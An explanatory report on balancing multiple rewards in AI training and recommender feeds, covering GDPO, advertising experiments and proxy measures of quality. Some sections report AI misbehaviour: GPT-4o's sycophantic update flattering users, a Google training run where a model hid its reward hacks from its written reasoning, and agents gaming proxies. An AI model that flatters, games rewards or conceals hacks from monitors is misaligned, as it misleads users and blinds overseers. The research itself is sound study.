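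This calculation can erase differences between rewards, so the model can get the same signal for satisfying one objective as for satisfying both. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the advantages are the same.

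Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, propose applying the calculation to each reward separately before adding the results:

advantage = *w*₁ × (*r*₁ − average₁) / deviation₁ + *w*₂ × (*r*₂ − average₂) / deviation₂ + …

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before that step, if one of two responses earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 for earning one of the two rewards and 1.41 for earning both.

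GDPO does not preserve every difference. When three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, each totals 1, and GDPO with equal weights gives no signal because the two sets of normalised values are exact opposites and cancel out. Liu and colleagues use this example but write that GDPO still gives a signal.

They compared the two methods on three tasks. In the tool-use task, the objectives were calling the right software tool and using the right format. In the mathematics task, they were giving the correct answer and staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The coding task had three objectives, which were passing the tests, keeping answers short and avoiding bugs. When trained on all three, models using GDPO passed about as many tests as those using GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. The table shows results for tool use and for AIME,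 a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
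| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME: accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME: answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives in every case shown, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier mathematics tests. All three models were still somewhat less accurate on AIME than before training, so the conflict between short and correct answers remained.

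Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem. In the tool-use task, that version learned to call tools about as well as GRPO but never produced the right format.

### When changing the weights does little

The mathematics experiments give another reason why weights do not carry over. Models learn to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. With both methods, they earned nearly full marks for length within about 100 training steps, while correctness at first fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers changed little. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A weight's effect therefore depends on how hard each objective is for the model, so a stronger model or an easier set of problems could need a different weight to reach the same balance.

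Changing the reward worked better than changing the weights. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. But the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily relaxed the limit, as a designer would expect.

Normalising each reward also changes what a weight means. Suppose 16 responses can each earn 1 for meeting the length limit. If only one fails, its normalised length reward is −3.75. If eight fail, each gets −0.97. The same weight penalises a failure almost four times as heavily when one response fails as when eight do. GDPO makes the units of the rewards irrelevant, but its weights no longer represent how much of one objective the designer would give up for another.

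### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

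Adding a reward can change which answer scores highest even if the weight on the main reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone. If user ratings are added and both rewards have a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.2. With the main weight still at 1, this happens whenever the weight on user ratings exceeds about 0.67.

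OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward measured. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

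OpenAI gave no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the ratings. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement on the same update, adds that a single default personality cannot suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. One set of weights may therefore be wrong for many users, even within a single assistant.

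### Training on written reasoning at Google

Google found a related problem when training also acts on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to check for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model released that October, analyses a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model.

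Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

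The model had apparently learned to stop mentioning its hacks while continuing to use them. So a reward or penalty that makes sense for a final answer can do harm when it also applies to text that engineers need for monitoring.

### Advertising in assistants

An assistant that carries advertising has the same two objectives as a feed, but it can keep them further apart. In a feed, each advertisement takes a place that a post could have had. Developers can train an assistant to write answers without any reward for revenue and have a separate system choose a labelled advertisement to show beside each answer, so the model's training doesn't need a weight between revenue and quality. The examples of reward signals that OpenAI gave in 2025 do not include revenue.

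This separation protects the answer only if no other reward indirectly favours revenue. Advertising earns more when people use the assistant more, and people may return more often to an assistant that agrees with them. A company could therefore favour revenue without mentioning it, by raising the weight on user approval. To check the separation, someone would need to know how the company places advertisements, all the rewards it uses, and the measures that decide which version it releases.

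### What does carry over

Roy (2024) concludes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no universal solution exists and that designers have to choose tools to fit each application. Many of these tools work in more than one field, although the weights do not.

GDPO spread quickly after its publication in January 2026. *Decomposer* uses it for music, *APE* (2026) to improve prompts for image generators, and *C-MORAL* (2026) to design molecules. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train agents that search for information. These projects show that the method is easy to apply elsewhere, though not that it always works best.

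At JD.com, Mao and colleagues found that both GRPO and GDPO became unstable late in training, with sharp drops in accuracy and completeness. Their alternative computes a separate update for each objective and ranks the objectives, with basic quality first. It then removes from each later update any part that overlaps with the directions of earlier ones. It also caps the size of the update in each direction so that no single objective can dominate. On completeness, the new method beat GDPO by 6.48% and GRPO by 10.53%. Its coverage of 22.8% was also closest to the target of about 22%, compared with 23.8% for GRPO and 24.5% for GDPO. These results come from the team's own task, but they show that a remedy developed on mathematics and code can still need changes for an online retailer.

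A procedure for finding rewards can also transfer between tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 24 set-ups on four robot-arm tasks and settled on a simple recipe. One of its rules is to keep the current reward function unless a new one beats it. Two versions of the recipe, which writes a new reward for each task, then ranked first and second against earlier methods across 21 tasks, including walking robots and simulated care. They kept those ranks when every task used during development was excluded.

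The tests that Knox and colleagues used on cars are just as easy to apply to a feed. Suppose a good video scores 1, a scam scores −50 and an empty feed scores 0. A feed with one scam for every 50 good videos then scores the same as an empty feed. For someone who watches 120 videos a day, that is more than two scams a day. A company can do this calculation before it trains anything, and people who know nothing about machine learning can judge whether that rate is acceptable.

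Weights can carry over from one system to another when they are prices in a common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a car's driving in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a death is worth $11.60, whatever the car or road. To do the same for a feed, a company would have to find out how much money better content is worth to its users, and the amount would probably differ between groups of users.

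## Do revenue and quality conflict in the long run?

The live tests at Kuaishou, Avito and Pinterest's home feed lasted between one day and two weeks, but users who dislike a feed may take much longer to leave it. If poor quality does drive them away, the company loses later revenue, so a company that plans far enough ahead will protect quality for the sake of profit. Much of the conflict would then come from focusing on short-term revenue, and engineers could reduce it by training agents on long-term revenue instead.

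The opposing view is that many users stay even when quality falls, because unpleasant content can hold their attention or because they have no good alternative. If so, even a company focused on long-term revenue would choose more advertising or worse content than its users want.

Both views can be partly right. On the curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10, let *r* be what the company would earn from its full audience. A company that ignores the future picks *r* = 10 and a quality of 0. Suppose that only a share *q*/10 of users stays in the long run. Long-run revenue is then

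*r* × *q*/10 = *r* − *r*³/100,

which peaks when *r* is about 5.77 and quality is 6.67. Patience raises quality a long way, but users would prefer a quality of 10, at which the company earns nothing. How much of the conflict remains depends on how strongly users react, which only long experiments can measure.

### Discount factors and the length of a test

An agent's discount factor determines how patient it is. Suppose heavy advertising earns 10 in the first month but drives away 2% of the remaining audience every month, while light advertising earns 9 a month and drives nobody away. With a monthly discount factor *γ*, the returns are

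heavy = 10 / (1 − 0.98*γ*) and light = 9 / (1 − *γ*).

Heavy advertising earns a higher discounted return than light advertising at a discount factor of 0.8 (46.3 versus 45), but a lower one at 0.9 (84.7 versus 90). The agent switches from heavy to light advertising at a discount factor of about 0.85.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If a user makes 100 requests a month and each request is one step, a monthly discount factor of 0.85 corresponds to 0.998 per request. An agent with a factor of 0.9 per request values a reward one month away at less than 0.003% of its full value. Pinterest's agents consider only the current request, so they give that reward no weight.

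A high discount factor also helps only if the training data show the delayed effect. In this example, a two-week test would show heavy advertising bringing in about 11% more revenue and losing about 1% of users. Heavy advertising doesn't bring in less revenue per month than light advertising until the seventh month, or less in total until the twelfth.

### What Google learned about search advertising

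Google's search advertising team found that people change how they respond to ads over several months. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured "ads blindness", a decline in users' willingness to click on ads, and its opposite, "sightedness".

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not work well. Adding advertisements to a page immediately changes how many clicks it gets, and the size of this direct effect varies with the seasons and with other changes to the site. This variation can easily hide a small change in users' habits.

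The team therefore gave both groups identical pages after the test, which usually lasted about three months. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned during the test. To measure this learning while the test was still running, the team also showed the new version to a fresh random group each day. Those users saw the same page as the long-term group but had almost no experience of it, so the team could compare the two groups to see the effect of learning.

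The paper *Focus on the Long-Term* reports that users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. It attributes this shift to the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to.

Google acted on these findings. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They call the belief that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view".

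This is the best evidence that revenue and quality don't conflict for a patient company, but it comes from Google's own staff and concerns the quality of advertisements, not of the search results around them. Search advertisers usually pay for clicks, so Google loses money when people start to ignore advertisements, even if they keep using its search engine.

The team also built models that use short-term measurements to predict the long-term effect of a change. If an engineer added such a prediction to an agent's reward, even an agent with a discount factor of zero would take later effects into account. But training data for these models is scarce, because each long study provides only one example.

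### Pandora's experiment with audio advertising

In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyse an experiment on Pandora, a US internet radio service that interrupts music with advertisements. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million listeners. They published a first version in 2018.

Pandora put 19% of its listeners into ten groups and kept each person in the same group throughout. Nine groups had 3, 4 or 6 advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. A larger control group kept the existing schedule of 4 breaks with 1.5 advertisements each. The actual difference between groups was smaller than planned because the experiment changed only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, and because Pandora sometimes had no suitable advertisement to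 play.

In Pandora's experiment, playing one more advertisement per hour than in the control group, an increase of 27.6%, reduced listening time in the final month by 2.08%. About 40% of this drop came from people who had stopped listening, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from people who listened for less time each day. The number of advertisements per hour affected listening far more than how Pandora divided them into breaks.

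Listeners' reaction to the extra advertising took 12 to 15 months to level off. At first, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, it reduced listening by 0.07%, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

Goli and colleagues agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the company should do, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The last column of the table shows advertisements per hour multiplied by listening time.

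| Breaks per hour × advertisements per break | Advertisements per hour | Listening time, final month | Advertisements heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.74 | +1.8% | −23% |
| 4 × 1 | 3.08 | +1.1% | −14% |
| Control | 3.63 | – | – |
| 4 × 2 | 4.25 | −1.8% | +15% |
| 6 × 2 | 5.02 | −2.9% | +34% |

Even after 21 months, the group with the most advertising heard about a third more advertisements in total than the control group. Listeners reacted more strongly over time, but far too little to make extra advertising self-defeating. More advertising also increased subscription revenue, because more listeners paid $4.99 a month to remove the advertisements.

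The number of advertisements heard is an imperfect measure of revenue, because advertisers might pay less for each one if Pandora offered many more. Still, the experiment suggests that revenue and quality conflict in the long run, though less than in the short run.

A later experiment on Pandora confirmed that listeners react slowly. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied the number of advertisements for more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. A company that stopped such a test after six months would see all the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening. The study also found that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions, without losing advertising profit, by giving some users more advertisements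 and others fewer. Personalizing advertisements in this way could leave listeners as a whole worse off.

### Facebook users who never see advertisements

Facebook has run an even longer experiment. Since 2013 it has shown almost no advertisements to a random group of users, which included 0.5% of all users in 2022. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some from outside it. Four of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

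The survey offered each person a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median amount people wanted was $31.04 among users with advertisements and $31.95 among users without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10%.

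On this evidence, advertising at 2022 levels took little value away from Facebook's users, perhaps because useful advertisements made up for annoying ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a search engine experiment in which people who saw more advertisements were more satisfied. Revenue and quality may not conflict where advertisements help people find what they want.

However, the survey included only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days. This excluded anyone who had already left because of the advertisements, so the study may understate the harm. The study also compared normal advertising with almost none, so it does not show what would happen if Facebook added more advertisements.

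Users shown advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because advertisements lead people to other sites rather than because they make Facebook worse. Either way, removing all advertisements would increase viewing time by only about 10%, and the company would earn nothing from that time.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, tested how removing advertisements affects people who are used to them. Nearly 2,000 US adults installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for six weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid almost all Facebook advertisements from one group and replaced another group's personalised advertisements with generic ones. Before the change, participants saw about one advertisement for every eight posts and comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes that people engage less when advertisements are more frequent or less relevant, so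 Facebook has some reason to limit advertisements and keep them relevant.

### Toxic posts

Advertising takes up space that users might prefer to fill with something else. Other poor content creates a harder conflict because it can increase use. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment in which researchers hid rude and hostile posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The experiment took place in the summer of 2022, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

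The team recruited 742 people who often used social media on a computer. After observing them for two weeks, the team used a browser extension to hide toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The extension hid a text if a program predicted that more than 30% of readers would call it toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies.

People in this group used Facebook for 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the advertising prices of the time, the researchers estimated the lost revenue at $440 across all users, or about 60 cents each. Users' own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter.

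A separate survey of 4,120 people suggests why toxic posts increase use. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing for doing so. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts, but not posts that merely contained swearing, which suggests that they disliked the hateful ones. In a revised abstract from May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

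The six-week experiment was too short to show whether revenue and quality conflict in the long run. If toxic posts slowly drive people away, the experiment would have missed most of the benefit of hiding them. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, its users might also write fewer of them, and nobody knows how that would affect engagement over several years.

Two newer experiments found smaller trade-offs or none. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. It reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower and constructive discussion higher. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

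The difference may come from what replaces the toxic posts. The 2022 extension only hid content, while the extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could also reorder and add content. A platform has many other posts to show, so the 2022 result may overstate what it would lose. But users' enjoyment does not itself bring in revenue, and even a small loss of advertising revenue could discourage a company from making the change.

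### Economic models of quality and patience

Optimizing for long-run revenue cannot remove a conflict that comes from how a company charges for its content. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) studies a monopoly that sells access to its content and shows advertisements. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform wants to reach people who would pay little or nothing for access. But a cheap plan also attracts people who would have paid more, so the platform has to lower its price for them too. It gives up more revenue this way when its content is better, so it has less reason to invest in quality.

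In their simplest example, a consumer values content of quality *q* at *θq*, where *θ* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each consumer who gets access also brings in advertising revenue *a*, and quality costs 0.1*q*². At a price *p*, everyone with *θ* above *p*/*q* buys, so profit is

(*p* + *a*)(1 − *p*/*q*) − 0.1*q*².

The best price is (*q* − *a*)/2, as long as *a* is below *q*. The table shows what the platform chooses. The last column is the total gain to all consumers after paying the price.

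| Advertising revenue per consumer | Quality | Price | Consumers with access | Consumers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 58% | 0.21 |
| Just below 0.37 | 1.11 | 0.37 | 67% | 0.25 |
| Above 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Quality falls from the start, but consumers as a group gain at first because access becomes cheaper and more people get it. Past the cutoff, the platform gives worthless content to everyone and relies on advertising for revenue. Quality collapses suddenly in this example but declines smoothly in others. More generally, Ichihashi and colleagues prove that in their main model a platform chooses the highest quality when it is funded by subscriptions, lower quality when its funding is mixed, and the lowest when it is funded only by advertising.

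The main model omits the effect that matters most to the patient company, that better content attracts more attention and makes advertising more valuable. When Ichihashi and colleagues add this effect, more profitable advertising can raise quality instead. Quality also brings in advertising revenue in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models chat assistants funded by advertising and subscriptions. A very tight limit on advertising therefore leads the platform to cut quality for people who would pay little. In the paper's main example, consumers do best under a moderate limit, and even a complete ban is better for them than a limit that allows only a little advertising.

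*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) studies how patience affects the outcome when a seller chooses a product's quality and price and a buyer learns its value by using it. In one example, the buyer expects a value of one-half before the first purchase. With almost no patience, the seller profits most from that first sale and provides a quality close to zero, much like a news site with misleading headlines. As patience grows, the seller moves towards the design with the greatest total benefit, but the price rises until the seller keeps almost all of that benefit. For a feed, the price could be advertising, so users might get excellent posts and still be little better off than without the feed.

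Tastes can also change during a test. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight models listeners who come to like a style of music as they hear more of it, then grow tired of it. Suppose listeners rate an unfamiliar style 2 in the first month, and the rating rises by 1 each month until it reaches 8. A familiar style starts at 6 and loses 0.25 a month. Over the first three months, the familiar style averages 5.75 and the new one 3, so most companies would drop the new one. But over a full year, the new style averages 6.25 and the familiar one about 4.6.

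Longer tests would solve part of this problem. Knight adds that a platform may mistake habits it has created for fixed preferences. If it plays mostly one style, people choose that style more often, and its predictions look accurate. In the model, moderate prediction error can therefore help listeners by exposing them to more unfamiliar music and less overplayed music, but too much error makes them worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, notes that the model uses no data on real subscribers and that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on errors.

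### Market power

The argument for patience depends on users being able to leave. If, on the earlier curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10, half of the users stay however bad the feed becomes and the rest stay in proportion to quality, long-run revenue is *r* − *r*³/200. It peaks when *r* is about 8.16 and quality is 3.33. That is half the quality that an equally patient company chose when everyone could leave, because the company now loses fewer users by lowering quality.

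Extra advertising raises the total number of advertisements people see as long as a 1% increase drives away less than 1% of use. On Pandora, a 1% increase drove away 0.07% of use. For television, where viewers can change channel at once, Goli and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate of about 2.5%. At that rate, 10% more advertising would mean about 17% fewer advertisements seen. The television estimate did not come from an experiment, and Goli and colleagues found that non-experimental methods greatly exaggerated listeners' reaction on Pandora. Even so, the gap shows why a result from one market may not hold in another.

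Experiments on individuals can also miss part of the reaction to added advertisements. If a social network adds them for everyone and some people leave, those who remain have less reason to stay. A test on a few users can miss this effect because their friends are still there. Rivals may also respond to the wider change by advertising that they interrupt users less.

Competition does not always protect quality, though. When the browser extension hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. If only one platform removes such posts, it may therefore lose users to its rivals. If every platform had to remove them, users would have fewer places to find them, and each company would probably lose fewer users.

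## Does the measured quality match what people value?

Every method so far balances revenue against a measure of quality. If that measure doesn't match what people value, a better method only reaches the wrong result more reliably. Suppose a company requires a quality score of at least 9 and bases the score on viewing time. A feed of videos that people can't stop watching but later regret would meet the requirement. Adjusting the balance between revenue and quality, or voting on the weights, wouldn't reveal the problem because the company's figures would still show high quality.

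Companies use such substitutes, called proxies, because they need a number for every item, like the predicted chance of a click, to decide what to show. The review article *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a broad goal, such as keeping people entertained, doesn't help a system choose a post for a particular person at a particular moment.

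### Five measures of quality

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | What attracts people before they have seen the content | Misleading titles also attract clicks |
| Viewing time | What holds attention | Habit and irritation can hold attention too |
| Survey answers | What people say they want when they think about it | Few people answer |
| Expert ratings | Standards that users can't easily check, such as accuracy | Experts can rate only a small share of items |
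| Return to the service | Whether people come back | The result arrives late and doesn't show which item was responsible |

Companies have moved in both directions between viewing data and explicit feedback. Milli, Pierson and Garg note in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) that Netflix came to rely more on what people watch than on how they rate it, because viewing data are more plentiful. YouTube put less emphasis on views and more on likes and dislikes, to discourage misleading titles.

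Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, since stated preferences may not predict behaviour. However, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) cites a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using predicted survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates their rankings.

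### Attributes missing from the reward

An agent can actively reduce an objective that its reward omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who values several attributes of the world, all of which compete for a limited resource, and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, and increase its reward.

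The example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The figures below are illustrative and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

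| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Value of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises at every step, but the value of the feed rises only at first and then falls below where it began. A company that tracked only the reward would not notice the decline.

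A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The designer must want more of every attribute, and increasing any attribute must use up some of the shared resource. The reward function must stay fixed while the agent increases the reward as far as it can. Trade-offs must eventually become so bad that increasing any attribute further is impossible or not worthwhile. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. In the table, by contrast, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero.

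The assumption that all attributes compete is the least likely to hold in a real feed. Some objectives improve together, as in the playlists, where choosing songs that fitted together better also made predictions more accurate. Companies also change their rewards and often stop optimizing before an agent reaches the extreme. The theorem is therefore not a reason to avoid proxies altogether. In the table, the incomplete reward helps until revenue and engagement quality reach 5, and does harm only after that.

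Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this observation to propose updating the reward regularly. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it, divided by the resource that increase uses. In the first row, sensitivity is 0.5 for the two rewarded attributes and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers are rewarding the right things. In the third row, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the designers should stop or choose a new reward. Regular updates improve the outcome as long as the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

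Another remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything the reward leaves out. This is safe, but in the first row it would block all progress, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. Combining the two remedies gives the best outcome in the model. At each update, the designers reward only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed. They still need to know how much diversity and well-being matter at each point, so someone has to keep checking the attributes that are hardest to measure.

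Adding a reward for a step toward the goal can also lead an agent to pursue that step instead of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines this problem. Suppose a film service gives its agent 100 each time a user finds a film they love, and the user then watches for about 50 steps before searching again. An agent that helps people find films earns about 2 per step. If the designers also give 5 for each step of browsing, because browsing leads to films, the agent earns more by keeping people browsing forever.

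### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested on Twitter (now X) whether a ranking that predicts engagement also shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets in a random order, without advertisements. For each post, they reported whether they wanted to see others like it and how it made them feel. They also judged whether political posts were hostile to the other side.

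Many people took part more than once. In a longer preprint with the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report 1,730 completed responses and the averages below. In the last two rows, −1 means "no", 0 means "indifferent" and 1 means "yes".

| Measure | Newest posts | Ranked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts that express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Posts hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
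| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | 0.519 | 0.465 |

Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranked feed increases the time people spend on the platform. Engagement and stated preferences therefore conflicted for political posts. For posts in general, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, so engagement is a poor but still somewhat useful measure of what they want.

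Part of the difference between the feeds may be due to Elon Musk's posts, which appeared 1,387 times among the ranked posts, about 8% of the total, and 151 times among the newest ones. A news report at the time alleged that Twitter had artificially boosted his posts, which Musk denied.

The researchers then simulated a third feed by picking the ten posts each person most wanted to see from that person's roughly 20. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and fewer partisan or hostile posts. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

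Asking people what they want can therefore improve a feed for its reader while leaving out something that matters to others, in this case contact with opposing views. Breaking ties between equally popular posts in favor of the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Both simulations had only 20 posts per person to choose from, and about half of those came from the engagement ranking. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts by political opponents.

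The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats. The study covers a single moment, so it does not measure any effect of the ranking on what people write or whom they follow.

A newer study suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better measures of what people value than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values in posts that X's ranking favoured. The table shows the correlation between people's values and those in the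 posts they acted on.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a like, so arguing in replies could lead the system to show people more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on people's own actions cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

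### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a similar choice of signals in 2018, and internal documents later revealed some of the results. According to documents described by Metz, a CNN Business reporter, users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less in late 2017 than before. The company also cited research that passively watching videos and reading articles was bad for people's well-being. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

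Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. At the end of January, a second Fortune article (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%. Facebook was therefore willing to give up some of users' time for what it considered quality, at least in the short term.

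Facebook measured quality by counting interactions. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. The company then applied multipliers based on the relationship between the people involved.

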